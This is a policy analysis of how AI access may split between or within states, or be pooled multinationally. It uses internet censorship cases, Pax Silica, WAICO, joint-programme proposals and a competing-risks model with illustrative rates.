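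The blackout also divided Iranians. In February a mobile operator close to the Revolutionary Guard began selling "Internet Pro", a less restricted service for people who could prove a business, academic or scientific role. *Iran's two-tier internet access fuels anger and exposes cracks in the regime* (Lister and Karimi, 2026) reports that the service followed complaints from companies hurt by the January restrictions. Others bought access on the black market. For *The price of access*, Payande (2026) interviewed ten business owners, technicians and users and found that a gigabyte of uncensored data cost at least 40 times as much as before the war.

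Iran's government was divided. According to Filter.Watch (2026), a project that monitors Iranian censorship, opponents of open access used their position in the Supreme National Security Council to order the February shutdown. This was a coupled split because one decision cut Iran off from other countries and separated Iranians with approved jobs from those without.

### A second wall in Henan

In August 2023 people in Henan, China's third most populous province, began reporting that they could not open websites that worked elsewhere in the country. Wu, Zohaib and colleagues (2025), in *A Wall Behind A Wall*, tested whether the province had its own filter. They rented pairs of servers in seven Chinese cities and three places abroad. One server in each pair sent the opening message of an encrypted connection, which included a website's name, to servers in other places. The receiving servers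 accepted connections but never answered, and the researchers blocked both ends from sending messages to close the connection. Any such message that arrived must therefore have come from equipment along the route.

On 10 July 2024, researchers tested connections from seven Chinese cities using the names of 10,000 popular websites. The national firewall blocked about 479 of the names on connections to other countries. Only in Zhengzhou, Henan's capital, did connections to other Chinese cities also fail, for an average of 122 names. The researchers traced the blocking of these domestic connections to equipment in China Unicom's provincial network, two steps closer to the user than the national firewall.

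They also tested 227 million domain names every week between December 2023 and March 2025, apart from a seven-month gap. Henan's filter blocked 4,196,532 of them at some point, more than five times the 741,542 that the national firewall blocked. Only 479,247 names appeared on both lists, so the province was not simply copying the national list.

These totals exaggerate the effect on residents. Henan's operators sometimes blocked every address with a common ending, such as .com.au, and lifted the block days later. Among the million most popular domains, a blocked domain stayed blocked for an average of 36 days in Henan, compared with 174 days under the national firewall. The Henan filter also failed to read most connections. It could stop only about a fifth of those it targeted, according to an estimate based on a sample of traffic at an American university.

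Someone in Henan could regain access to these sites by moving to the next province, so on the loose version this was a split within a state. It is less clear that the province was defying Beijing. More than a third of the blocked sites Wu and colleagues could classify dealt with business or computing, so they suggest that officials may have wanted to limit economic information after a local banking scandal led to protests in 2022. But they also allow that the filter might serve national policy.

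Internal documents leaked in September 2025 suggest that provincial filtering may be more widespread. *Geedge & MESA Leak* (Wu, 2025) reports that Geedge Networks, whose chief scientist is known as the father of the Great Firewall, also provides services to the governments of Xinjiang, Jiangsu and Fujian. Georgetown Security Studies Review interprets these contracts as a departure from central control. But they could equally mean that Beijing's own contractor was extending a national system, and the 2024 test found no separate provincial filter in Jiangsu.

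### Whether domestic splits followed national ones

*Digital Sovereignty Won't Save Us From Internet Shutdowns* (Vota, 2026) reports that India has ordered more shutdowns than any other country. They usually affect a district or a state, and state officials can order them without the central government. The longest restrictions were in Jammu and Kashmir, where the central government imposed a blackout in August 2019. Basic service returned in stages from January 2020, but high-speed mobile access did not return until February 2021.

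| Country | Early split between states | Early split within the state | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Blocking of foreign sites from 1996 | Xinjiang cut off for about ten months, 2009–10; Henan's filter by 2023 | Between states |
| Iran | Filtering from 2005 | Local shutdowns during later protests; access by profession in 2026 | Between states |
| Russia | LinkedIn blocked in 2016 | Mobile internet cut in Ingushetia during protests in 2018 | Between states |
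| India | 59 Chinese apps banned in June 2020 | Shutdowns in Kashmir from 2012 | Within the state |

Domestic splits followed national ones in three of the four countries. China's national controls came more than a decade before Henan's filter, and Iran's came more than a decade before its professional tiers. In both countries, the national controls gave officials equipment and experience they could use at home. Russia has also turned national tools inwards. In a December 2024 test, its regulator cut several regions of the North Caucasus off from many foreign services for about a day. India was the exception. It had occasionally blocked individual foreign sites but had no comparable national filter, and local officials could simply order mobile companies to switch off their service. In both patterns, governments first used whichever tool was easiest to apply.

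Four countries are a small sample, and observers may have missed early domestic filters. Connections from abroad did not trigger Henan's filter, so researchers outside China could not have found it with the remote tests they often use. They found it because residents complained. Shutdowns are easier to see and have become routine. Campaigners counted 296 in 54 countries in 2024, and *Digital Hopes, Real Power* (York, 2026) reports that the number rose to another record in 2025.

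The joint arrangement was older than most of these splits. RIPE NCC began work in 1992, and ICANN was in place before China's filter became sophisticated. But on the loose version, a domestic split came even earlier. In 1983 the US Defense Department moved its military traffic from the ARPANET, the research network from which the internet grew, to a separate network called MILNET. Compartments also came first in the nuclear case.

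Under the strict version, however, neither kind of split has happened in any of these cases. Xinjiang's isolation and Iran's blackouts each lasted less than a year, and China's firewall has never stopped most traffic with another country. Meanwhile, the registries and ICANN have run the shared layer for decades. But this result depends on counting all traffic together. China has blocked Google's main services for more than ten years, so a test of individual services would find a lasting split between China and the United States.

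### What carries over to AI

The internet's shared layer survived partly because its users gain from being on the same system. A country that left the common directory would risk losing contact with the rest of the world. AI has no addressing layer that every user needs, so this pressure to stay together is largely missing. A company in Paris that uses an American AI model, for example, loses nothing when the model becomes unavailable in Brazil.

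The root zone is also easy to copy. If ICANN deleted .ru, network operators who disagreed could keep using the previous day's file, and ICANN would lose much of its authority without cutting Russia off completely. Published model weights can be copied in the same way, whereas a company can switch off a model that it hosts.

ICANN refused to disconnect Russia after it invaded Ukraine, because ICANN had no mandate to punish anyone. The few companies that own frontier models, by contrast, have to obey their governments, as Anthropic did in June 2026. The closest AI equivalents of the internet's lower layers are open-source programming tools, published research and open weights, which developers on both sides of the Pacific use. These may stay shared for longer, but access to them does not guarantee access to the best models or the chips to run them.

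The Contrarian argues that AI is following the internet's path towards national enclosures, only faster, and notes that ChatGPT is unavailable in China, Russia and Iran. The comparison holds for the upper layers. But the internet services that national controls divided still shared a system of addresses and names, and a similar division in AI could leave much less shared.

The economic cost of closing the network also varied between countries. Lister and Karimi cite an estimate that Iran lost about $1.8 billion in two months. An analyst told the German broadcaster DW that Iran was imitating China's closed model without China's domestic search engines, cloud systems and social networks. China also has strong AI models of its own, so it could probably bear the economic cost of giving up American ones, while few other countries could.

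Iran's experience also suggests how a split between states in AI could lead to a split within one. Once a cut-off hurts domestic businesses, officials have a reason to exempt the most important users, which divides the country into people with access and people without. Internet Pro, for example, was open only to people in suitable professions. Washington's June list of approved organisations for Mythos 5 had a similar effect, though only for a few days.

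The 2016 handover is a poor guide to whether Washington would share a frontier programme. The Commerce Department gave up oversight of a public file that earned it nothing, whereas a joint AI programme might require private companies to share the assets their revenue depends on. The registries and ICANN also took shape before most governments saw the internet as a security problem, but most already see AI as one.

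Democracies can also put pressure on services that rely on the shared layer. CircleID's *Quad9’s Planned Departure From France* reported that in October 2026 Quad9, a domain name lookup service, planned to leave France because of orders to block sites in copyright cases. AI laboratories might leave a country for similar reasons.

Hosted AI also depends on the internet, so a network shutdown can split access to AI even without any rule about AI. During the blackout, most Iranians lost every foreign hosted model at once, but anyone who had already downloaded an open model could keep using it.

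## The argument that multinational arrangements will form first

The registries that hand out internet addresses were operating before most governments tried to divide the network, and AI has a similar early case. In April 2024 Britain and the United States agreed that their AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities, would run at least one joint test. Belfield recounts that ten countries and the European Union then agreed to form a network of such institutes, with a first meeting planned for November. At that time no government had stopped a developer from sending model weights abroad, and the Defense Department did not yet have its own sealed version of Claude. If we leave aside older secret military projects, the model-weights layer had a multinational arrangement, in the loose sense, before it had a split between or within states.

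These agreements did not give any institute the right to test anything, so Britain had nothing to enforce when the White House delayed British access to new American models in September 2026.

The case for expecting joint arrangements first is that frontier models are becoming too expensive for most countries to build alone, and countries that buy them fear losing access after seeing how quickly the US government can cut it off. The strength of this case depends on the kind of arrangement.

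### Four kinds of arrangement

In a supply club, states coordinate who makes and ships what AI needs, such as minerals, chips and chip machinery, but each member keeps its own AI programme. An access club lets members use technology that one of them owns, as the "trusted partners" scheme that G7 leaders discussed in June 2026 would have done. An inspection agency, such as the IAEA for nuclear material, checks whether states keep agreed rules. In a joint development programme, members build something together and share ownership, as the three countries behind Urenco do.

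A supply club can begin with a declaration that requires its members to give up nothing. An access club is worth joining only if the owner gives up some of its freedom to cut members off. Inspection means letting foreigners into sensitive buildings, and joint development requires governments to agree on money, secrets and who decides. We should therefore expect supply clubs to appear early and joint development late.

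### Pax Silica

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). Thirty-five countries, including some of those 25, had signed a looser AI Opportunity Statement. Taiwan takes part in Pax Silica but has not signed the declaration.

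The declaration is not a treaty and does not appear to bind anyone as one would, according to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*. Signatories get access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects, whereas those who signed only the Opportunity Statement have agreed symbolically on a "shared vision", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that the State Department is also planning Pax Pass, a scheme to speed up checks on partners' AI goods shipped through Panama.

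The nearest thing to joint construction is an industrial site in the Philippines. The government has offered about 1,620 hectares at New Clark City, north of Manila, for advanced electronics manufacturing. *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026), a Philippine news report, says it would be the first site any member has developed. As of mid-November, the Philippines had not signed the framework agreement for it, and critics said the site would displace farming and fishing communities.

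On 15 November ten participants signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration. They agreed to protect "sensitive technologies" and critical infrastructure together and to set up working groups on subjects such as supply chains and security. The State Department has proposed five such groups. According to the text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories also want to cooperate in enforcing their national rules against "undue access, influence, or control". The ten include India, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Britain, the only European country among them. The European Union, Germany and the Netherlands are in the wider group but did not sign.

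Singapore's experience shows that membership guarantees little. Singapore was a founding member and signed the San Francisco Declaration, but the American chip rule of the same week added it to the countries that need licences. It had no binding promise that it could accuse its partner of breaking, as a member of a supply club with binding obligations would have had.

Pax Silica therefore meets the loose test for a multinational arrangement in minerals and chips, because several states have signed a supply agreement. It does not meet the strict test, which requires binding quotas. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some commentators call it a "club" whose insiders could enforce choke points in the chip supply chain. Such a club would extend American export controls to more countries without giving those countries any control over American exports.

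### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, five months before Pax Silica began. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and eight more joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. By November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. Kazakhstan is on SESEC's list of the first 37, but Qatar is not, so Kazakhstan is probably the only country in both WAICO and Pax Silica.

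On paper WAICO is the more solid of the two, with a founding treaty, a council that takes decisions, a secretariat that carries them out and a headquarters in Shanghai. The council can admit observers and create subsidiary bodies. China became the first member to ratify the treaty when its legislature approved it on 6 November. Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman said the organisation was still being set up, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

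The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization mostly plans to offer training, hold policy exchanges, conduct joint research and match countries that need AI with suppliers. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a regional communications body that includes Russia, also lists common technical standards and support for open-source software. None of these tasks commits China to supply chips or requires any member to admit inspectors.

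Joining WAICO also brings a country little it could not get anyway, since any state can download the weights of most leading Chinese models. The organisation may matter more for standards. SESEC asks whether WAICO's open membership will lead to real variety or to members adopting Chinese-led standards. If those standards made Chinese systems hard to combine with American ones, countries could become divided between the two without any government imposing a ban, though this would take years.

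### Talks between Washington and Beijing

After a summit with China in September 2026, Washington also announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. When Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

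An incident channel is useful because it lets one side warn the other that a system has gone wrong, and neither side has to reveal or give up anything to set it up. It is much more limited than an inspection agency, and without a signed standing agreement it does not meet even the loose test for a multinational arrangement.

| Arrangement | Nearest kind | Members | Duties and powers | What members have built together |
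|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | Supply club | 25 signatories by August 2026 | No binding duties; ten members have agreed to set up working groups | Nothing yet; one industrial site planned |
| WAICO | Forum for standards and training | 38 founding members | A council takes decisions; published tasks include no duty to supply or admit inspectors | Nothing yet |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Early form of inspection | Ten countries and the EU at its founding | Members share test methods; none has a right to test another's models | Methods and joint tests |
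| US and Chinese dialogue | None yet | Two | A channel for incidents | Nothing |
| European supercomputing programme | Joint development of computers | An EU body and participating countries | Members pay shares and divide the computing time | LUMI and other supercomputers |

The European programme is the only one of the five with large shared machines. Its supercomputers in operation include LUMI in Finland and Jupiter in Germany, which has about 24,000 AI chips. Members share the computers but usually train separate models on them.

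### A joint programme without the leaders

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries such as France, Germany, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea build frontier models together. It calls them "AI bridge powers", meaning countries with good researchers, data and computers but too little of each to keep up alone. The 29 contributors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, and several members of an Oxford research group.

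The argument starts from a choice between dependency and weakness. A country that runs its hospitals and ministries on American or Chinese models risks the supplier copying its data, worsening the service or cutting it off. If it avoids those models to stay independent, it may fall behind in industry, science and defence. Shared ownership is a third option, which proponents expect to be more reliable than a single foreign supplier's goodwill because members with different interests would find it hard to agree to cut everyone else off.

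The economic reasoning depends on a difference between using a model and training it. The cost of use rises with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own. Training costs the same whether a model serves one country or twenty. Splitting that fixed cost is the main saving from a joint programme. The blueprint extrapolates two prices from past trends:

cost of a leading training run ≈ $0.48 billion × 2.4^(year − 2025)

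cost of a leading computing cluster ≈ $3 billion × 1.9^(year − 2025)

By 2028 a single training run would cost about $6.6 billion and the cluster for it about $20.6 billion. If ten countries shared the cluster equally, each would pay about $2.1 billion, which many rich countries could afford. But these figures leave out researchers' pay, failed experiments and all the other runs a laboratory makes in a year. The blueprint also quotes a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive of $5–10 billion per run as early as 2026, four to nine times what the formula gives for that year. The source cited for the underlying data warns that its estimates should be treated with caution.

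Even if the formula is right, the bill would keep growing. At the same rate, the 2029 cluster would cost each of the ten about $3.9 billion. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that people often cite as a model, can use an accelerator for decades, but an AI cluster falls behind the frontier within a few years, so members would have to renew their commitment through several elections.

The evidence on computing power is also discouraging. In October 2025 Epoch AI's list of large clusters showed the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries together. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, which would multiply the 79,000 several times. But its commitments of just over €20 billion are far below the more than $300 billion that American companies expected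 to spend in 2025. Abecassis and colleagues accept that matching this is impossible in the short term and propose to bet on better algorithms, reliability and safety. They cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek and France's Mistral as companies that came near the frontier with less money.

They are more optimistic about people. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 either work outside the United States and China or come from outside them. That count includes people born in, say, Canada or India who have worked in California for 20 years, and citation counts reflect older papers more than current engineering skill. The 87 is therefore an upper limit on how many of the 100 a joint project could "call home". The June order on Anthropic's models may have made some of these researchers easier to persuade. If so, a split between states would be helping to create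 a joint programme.

The strongest objection is that the plan assumes continued access to American chips. The blueprint notes this and says that ending the dependence would take a parallel investment in chipmaking. A bridge-power programme could protect its members if Washington cut off access to hosted models, but Washington could stop the programme by refusing export licences. The programme therefore has to form before any split over chips between the United States and its allies.

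Instead of joining a multinational project, governments could use open-weight models, which are cheaper and only a few months behind the best closed ones. The blueprint predicts that states will forbid the release of weights once models become dangerous enough, and that the gap will then widen. This is plausible, but until it happens a finance minister can reasonably ask what a project costing billions would provide that a free model does not. The contributors answer partly that the project is a form of insurance, since even if it failed to reach the frontier, its members would be left with trained staff, datasets and computers.

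### An allied programme with the United States in it

Belfield's allied project would include the leader, the United States. He envisages a partnership between the US government, allies in Europe, East Asia and the Five Eyes, and companies such as Nvidia, TSMC, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Unlike the joint programme of the bridge powers, it would carry out its largest training runs with companies that already know how to do them.

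His model is the programme that developed the F-35 fighter. The United States led it with Lockheed Martin as the main contractor, and allies joined in three tiers. Countries that paid more could get more technology and subcontracts, and they received their aircraft earlier. But the F-35 is also notorious for delays and overspending, which weakens the example. For AI, he suggests starting with a pilot project and increasing investment if it works. The partners would later bring in the remaining projects and only then seek agreements with adversaries.

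Belfield compares the allied project with one run by companies and one run by a single government. He ranks the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding confrontation and preventing misuse, and second for security. For feasibility he ranks it last, behind companies and then a national project. These rankings are one scholar's judgements, but he supports the allied project and still thinks it the hardest of the three to achieve, which suggests it is unlikely to form first.

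He rejects a joint project with China as neither feasible nor desirable. CERN and the International Space Station could include adversaries because their work had little direct military use. But a shared frontier model would give each side something it could use against the other, and a good chance to steal what was not shared.

### Intelsat

Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, shows that a technological leader will sometimes share ownership early. In 1962 the US Congress created a private company, Comsat, to develop communications satellites. In 1964 eleven countries set up Intelsat to jointly own a single global system. Comsat began with about 61 per cent of the shares, managed the system and cast votes in proportion to its stake, so other members could influence decisions but could not outvote the Americans. Under permanent agreements that took effect in 1973, no member could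 hold more than 40 per cent of the votes.

Intelsat was a joint programme that came before a split. The Soviet Union and its allies stayed out and founded a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. The two systems developed without breaking existing ties, because hardly any commercial satellite service had existed before.

The United States had to share the satellite system with foreign partners because a transatlantic call needs a ground station on each side of the ocean. The partners also had a simple way to divide power. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* finds that weighted voting suited early commodity organisations because they had narrow tasks and obvious measures of size, such as exports and imports. Satellite traffic was an equally obvious measure.

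AI differs on both points. An American model can answer a question from Paris with no French equipment except a computer and a network connection. A joint AI programme could weight votes by money, chips, researchers, data or use, and each choice would favour different members. Unlike Comsat in 1964, American laboratories also have a worldwide business to protect, so an Intelsat for AI would have been easier to set up before they had customers.

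### A club with an off-switch

A more radical design is based on the threat of sabotage described in *Superintelligence Strategy*. States would place most frontier computing power in a few secure sites under an international organisation, which would develop advanced AI there and limit what anyone could build elsewhere. The organisation and each member government could monitor and stop the work. They would start with graduated measures, such as shared off-switches, and intervene unilaterally only as a last resort. France, Britain or the European Union could start an open coalition and announce in advance which developments it would not tolerate.

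The design gives every state a switch because an organisation that held most of the world's computing power would be dangerous if a small group captured it. Spreading the power to stop work reduces that danger, but any member could then use a false alarm to delay a rival or extract a concession. The design could be a response to a crisis, but it is unlikely to come first, because the United States and China would have to surrender the machines that give them their lead. A coalition that threatened to act against projects in either country might also lead them to hide the work instead.

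### When states pool their effort

These proposals assume that states cooperate on expensive technology when it costs more than one state can pay, when the leading state gains from sharing, and when members can see whether others are cheating. Each condition holds in some layers of AI but not in others.

**Cost.** CERN was founded because accelerators had become too expensive for universities and then for small countries. Frontier AI is now too expensive for most countries, but the two leaders can still afford it. Belfield expects clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars by about 2030, which might strain even the largest companies. If costs reach that level and American investors hesitate, the US government could want partners for the first time. Until then, cost gives the bridge powers a reason to work together but gives the United States no reason to join them.

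The United States gains more from cooperating on hardware than on AI models. It can sell access to models it hosts and keep the weights, so it earns foreign money without sharing control. In the 1940s Britain and America each lost interest in an atomic partnership when they thought they were ahead, and American policy on models looks similar. But the United States relies on partners to make chips and needs minerals that China does not control, so it has built a club of countries to cooperate on hardware. For the same reason, allies that can withhold something it needs, such as the Netherlands with its chipmaking machines, have a better chance of a real bargain than allies that offer only money.

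**Detecting cheating.** Chips are also the best candidate for monitoring. Belfield thinks a chip register could begin with reports from just six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. Future chips could prove their location by answering a coded message, since a chip smuggled to another continent would take measurably longer to reply. Engineers could even design chips that start a large training run only after several governments approve it, which would give each government a veto. These features do not exist in today's leading chips and will take years to develop.

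Cheating inside a joint programme is harder to see, because a member who copies the weights leaves the originals in place. Cheating on a training limit may also become harder to detect if developers learn to spread one run across many smaller sites, since inspectors will have much less to look for. The bridge powers hope for this technique because it would let them train one model on computers in several countries. French and British researchers are already working on a version that keeps each country's data within its borders. Progress on distributed training would therefore make joint development easier and inspection harder.

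Together, the conditions favour a supply club for chips and minerals now. A joint programme among the bridge powers is possible if they act before their access to chips is in doubt. The conditions do not favour a shared frontier model that includes the United States, or an agency with power over both leaders.

### Weapons without a substitute

The historical record is another reason to doubt that an inspection agency will form early. Emery-Xu and colleagues looked for cases in which major powers had restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, and found no clear example. In the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, for instance, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up weapons that mattered less to them because both had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union still ran a large secret programme after signing.

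The finding rests on the absence of agreements among the few technologies important enough to count, so a single agreement between the leading powers would overturn the pattern. It also concerns limits on what the powers may develop, so it is not evidence against supply clubs, joint research or hotlines. It is still discouraging for limits on general AI, because nothing else does the same range of work. A government might more easily give up one narrow ability, such as helping to design pathogens, because it would keep every other use of its models. Rivals could begin inspecting each other under a limit of that kind.

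Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that non-proliferation regimes are the only multilateral option with a strong record for military technology. In such a regime, a few powers keep the technology, agree on some rules for its use, stop it from spreading and share the benefits with other states as compensation. Emery-Xu and colleagues also revive an idea from the 1940s, a monopoly in which one international body controls the most advanced work. This would need less intrusive monitoring than a system of separate national programmes, but states would lose some sovereignty. They think it is too early to say which option is most feasible.

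### Whether a club needs outsiders

If the non-proliferation record is the best guide, the most likely arrangement is one that keeps other countries out. This supports a common objection to the argument, which is that a club can attract members only by offering something outsiders lack. If so, a split between states must come before the club or at the same time.

Pax Silica formed after the American chip controls and the Chinese licences for rare earths, so the two governments had already restricted the trade it was meant to secure.

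The objection is weaker for things that did not exist before. Intelsat's members launched new satellites, and Europe's joint supercomputers gave member states machines that nobody had previously been able to use. Outsiders did not share these benefits, but they lost nothing they already had. A joint frontier model that the bridge powers built for themselves would be similar. The objection also fails for a club of rivals, which has no need to exclude anybody. The United States and the Soviet Union were both members of the IAEA from the start, and ICANN serves networks in countries that are at war with each other. But the IAEA was founded more than a decade after the nuclear split, and ICANN took shape before most governments saw the internet as a security problem.

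A supply club can also cause a split after it forms. In August 2026 Reuters saw a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed the AI Opportunity Statement. The Reuters report in TechCentral's *Leaked letter reveals US plan to split the world's AI alliances* (2026) described the letter as a warning that they could not also join China's group. The recipients would include close allies such as Japan and Australia, according to Fortune's *Washington tells allies to pick a side in the AI race* (2026). An American official told Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways". By October the State Department was giving much the same warning in public. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reported that China's foreign ministry replied to the San Francisco Declaration by rejecting exclusive groups and ideological dividing lines.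 WAICO says that any state may join.

The American threat to exclude countries from Pax Silica is weak by itself, because most would lose little more than some investment opportunities. Chip licences matter far more. Kazakhstan signed an investment deal worth up to $10 billion this year that involves Nvidia and would create a "data center valley", and Chinese companies invested a record $2.8 billion in the country in 2025, according to Fortune. The United States could end the Nvidia deal by refusing licences, whether or not Kazakhstan stayed in Pax Silica.

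Countries between the United States and China have leverage, since both powers want their minerals, electricity and markets. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls them "swing countries" and notes that Beijing has to court them while Washington already has a network of allies. Many of those allies are hedging too. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reported that the European Union signed up to Pax Silica while stressing digital sovereignty, which Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of the club, had dismissed as "backward and counterproductive". If Washington enforced its warning strictly, some of these countries might leave the club, and it would have fewer suppliers to offer the rest. If it does not, Pax Silica will remain a supply club whose members can buy from both sides.

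## How to put odds on the order

Which outcome comes first depends on how fast each cause works, so a reader could accept every argument for all three and still not know the answer. Medical statisticians face the same problem when a patient may die of heart disease or cancer. Their method, the competing-risks model, also suits splits and joint programmes.

### Rates and shares

The model gives each outcome a yearly rate, which is how often it would happen in an average year if conditions stayed the same. A rate of 0.5 means once every two years, or about a 1 in 730 chance on any given day. On the day when something finally happens, the chance that it is one outcome and not another depends only on how the rates compare:

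chance of coming first = the outcome's rate ÷ the sum of all the rates

chance that nothing happens within *t* years = e^(−sum × *t*)

Suppose, for illustration, that the annual rate is 0.5 for a split between states, 0.2 for a split within a state and 0.1 for a multinational arrangement. The sum is 0.8, so the chance that the split between states comes first is 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5 per cent. The chance that nothing happens within a year is e^(−0.8), about 45 per cent. Doubling all three rates would cut that chance to about 20 per cent but leave the odds on the order unchanged, so a forecaster can badly misjudge the timing and still get those odds right.

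The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models cut ties between countries and between colleagues at once, so it does not fit any one of the three outcomes. The model can treat such a coupled split as a fourth outcome. With an invented rate of 0.2 a year for this outcome, the sum of the rates rises to 1.0 and the chance of a year with none of the four falls to 37 per cent.

| Outcome | Yearly rate (invented) | Chance of coming first, without coupled splits | Chance of coming first, with coupled splits |
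|---|---|---|---|
| Split between states | 0.5 | 62.5% | 50% |
| Split within a state | 0.2 | 25% | 20% |
| Multinational arrangement | 0.1 | 12.5% | 10% |
| Both splits at once | 0.2 | not included | 20% |

In a fifth of cases, then, neither kind of split comes first. If these ties are counted as splits between states, such splits lead by 70 per cent to 20, but if they are counted as splits within a state, the lead shrinks to 50 per cent against 40. It is also easy to count a coupled split twice, once in each column. The rates would then be 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, and the shares 58, 33 and 8 per cent, which hides the ties and makes a joint programme look less likely than it is.

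### Strict and loose rates

Many of these events have already happened under the loose tests, and their order is on record. Odds are more useful for the strict tests, which count only lasting splits and working joint arrangements. A strict event is usually a loose event that survives, so the strict rate is the loose rate multiplied by the fraction that survive.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that loose splits within a state happen 1.5 times a year, loose splits between states once a year and signed arrangements once every two years. A domestic split then comes first half the time. But if 5 per cent of domestic splits last, compared with 20 per cent of splits between states and 10 per cent of arrangements, the strict rates are 0.075, 0.2 and 0.05 a year. A split between states then comes first about 62 per cent of the time and a domestic split only 23 per cent. The difference in survival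 is plausible. The United States restored access to GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 within weeks, whereas its chip controls on China are in their fifth year.

The layers differ as well. The next table gives invented strict rates for the three layers closest to the use of frontier models.

| Layer | Between states | Within a state | Multinational | Likeliest to come first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Between states, 80% |
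| Model weights | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Within a state, 50% |
| Hosted access | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Between states, 60% |

The chip rate is high because two governments are obstructing the trade. The rate for a split between states over model weights is low because Chinese developers publish theirs, whereas secrecy rules could cause a split within the United States by closing an American model to uncleared staff. If the layers moved independently, we could add the rates, and the first event in any layer would have a 63 per cent chance of being a split between states. Two-thirds of the rate for such splits comes from chips, so a single answer for AI as a whole is mostly an answer about chips.

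### Why history cannot supply the rates

In the atomic bomb project, a split within the state came first. By a loose definition, the same was true of the internet. Two cases are weak evidence of a pattern, because two such results in a row would happen one time in 16 if the true chance were only 25 per cent, and one time in four if it were 50 per cent.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for small samples counts each possible outcome as if it had already come first once. Adding the two precedents puts the domestic split first in three cases out of five, or 60 per cent. Under the strict definition, however, the joint arrangement came first on the internet, which gives 40 per cent each to the domestic split and the joint arrangement, and 20 per cent to the split between states. Changing the definition in one case therefore moves the estimate for the domestic split by 20 points. Both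 cases are also famous because governments fought over them, so they may not be typical of new technologies.

Even good estimates of the rates would hold only until the first event. In the original example, a split within a state is twice as likely as a joint arrangement to come second after a split between states. But the split between states might frighten allies into seeking guarantees, as the June order did. Within days of that order, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme. If such fears tripled the rate for joint arrangements to 0.3, they would come second 60 per cent of the time. The split could also lower that rate, since allies that respond by building their own models have less need for a shared one.

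### What forecasters expect

Several forecasting sites ask whether the US government will take over an AI laboratory, but they word the question differently. Metaculus, where members post probabilities without betting money, asks whether the government will take control of any American AI company or project before 2029 (*Will the US government take control of any US AI company*, 2025). The odds there were 20 per cent in autumn 2025 and 23 per cent by June 2026.

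To compare forecasts with different deadlines, we can turn each one into the yearly rate that would produce it:

yearly rate = −ln(1 − probability) ÷ years left

For 23 per cent with two and a half years left, this gives 0.26 ÷ 2.5, or about 0.10 a year. The autumn forecast had over three years left, so its implied rate was about 0.07. The implied rate therefore rose by about half, although the odds rose by only three points.

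On Kalshi, an American exchange, people trade for real money on whether the US government will take "operational control" of a private AI company or project before 2030. PredictMarketCap's *Will the US government take control of any AI company or project* (2026) recorded odds of 37 per cent on 18 March, and Octagon AI recorded 40 per cent in June. Octagon AI writes that traders expect a takeover, but odds of 40 per cent mean they think it less likely than not. Few people were involved, and they had traded only 419 contracts. In April the price fell nine points, then recovered two days later for no apparent reason.

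Odds are higher where the wording is looser. Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, on a site that uses play money, separates hard nationalisation from soft. Hard nationalisation gives the government comprehensive control. For example, staff become federal employees with clearances, and the government owns and classifies the research. Soft nationalisation requires only some forms of federal oversight, which can include permanent government liaisons inside the company. Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030* uses the same labels. In October 2025 its odds for any frontier company were 75 per cent for soft nationalisation and 40 per cent for hard, though only two people had answered. Those odds imply a rate for soft nationalisation well over twice the rate for hard.

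| Event | Source and date | Odds | Implied yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government controls an AI company or project before 2029 | Metaculus, June 2026 | 23% | 0.10 |
| US government has operational control of one before 2030 | Kalshi, via Octagon AI, June 2026 | 40% | 0.14 |
| Soft nationalisation of any frontier company before 2030 | Metaculus, October 2025 | 75% | 0.33 |
| Hard nationalisation of any frontier company before 2030 | Metaculus, October 2025 | 40% | 0.12 |
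| US and China agree to limit frontier AI before 2029 | Metaculus, June 2026 | 9% | 0.04 |
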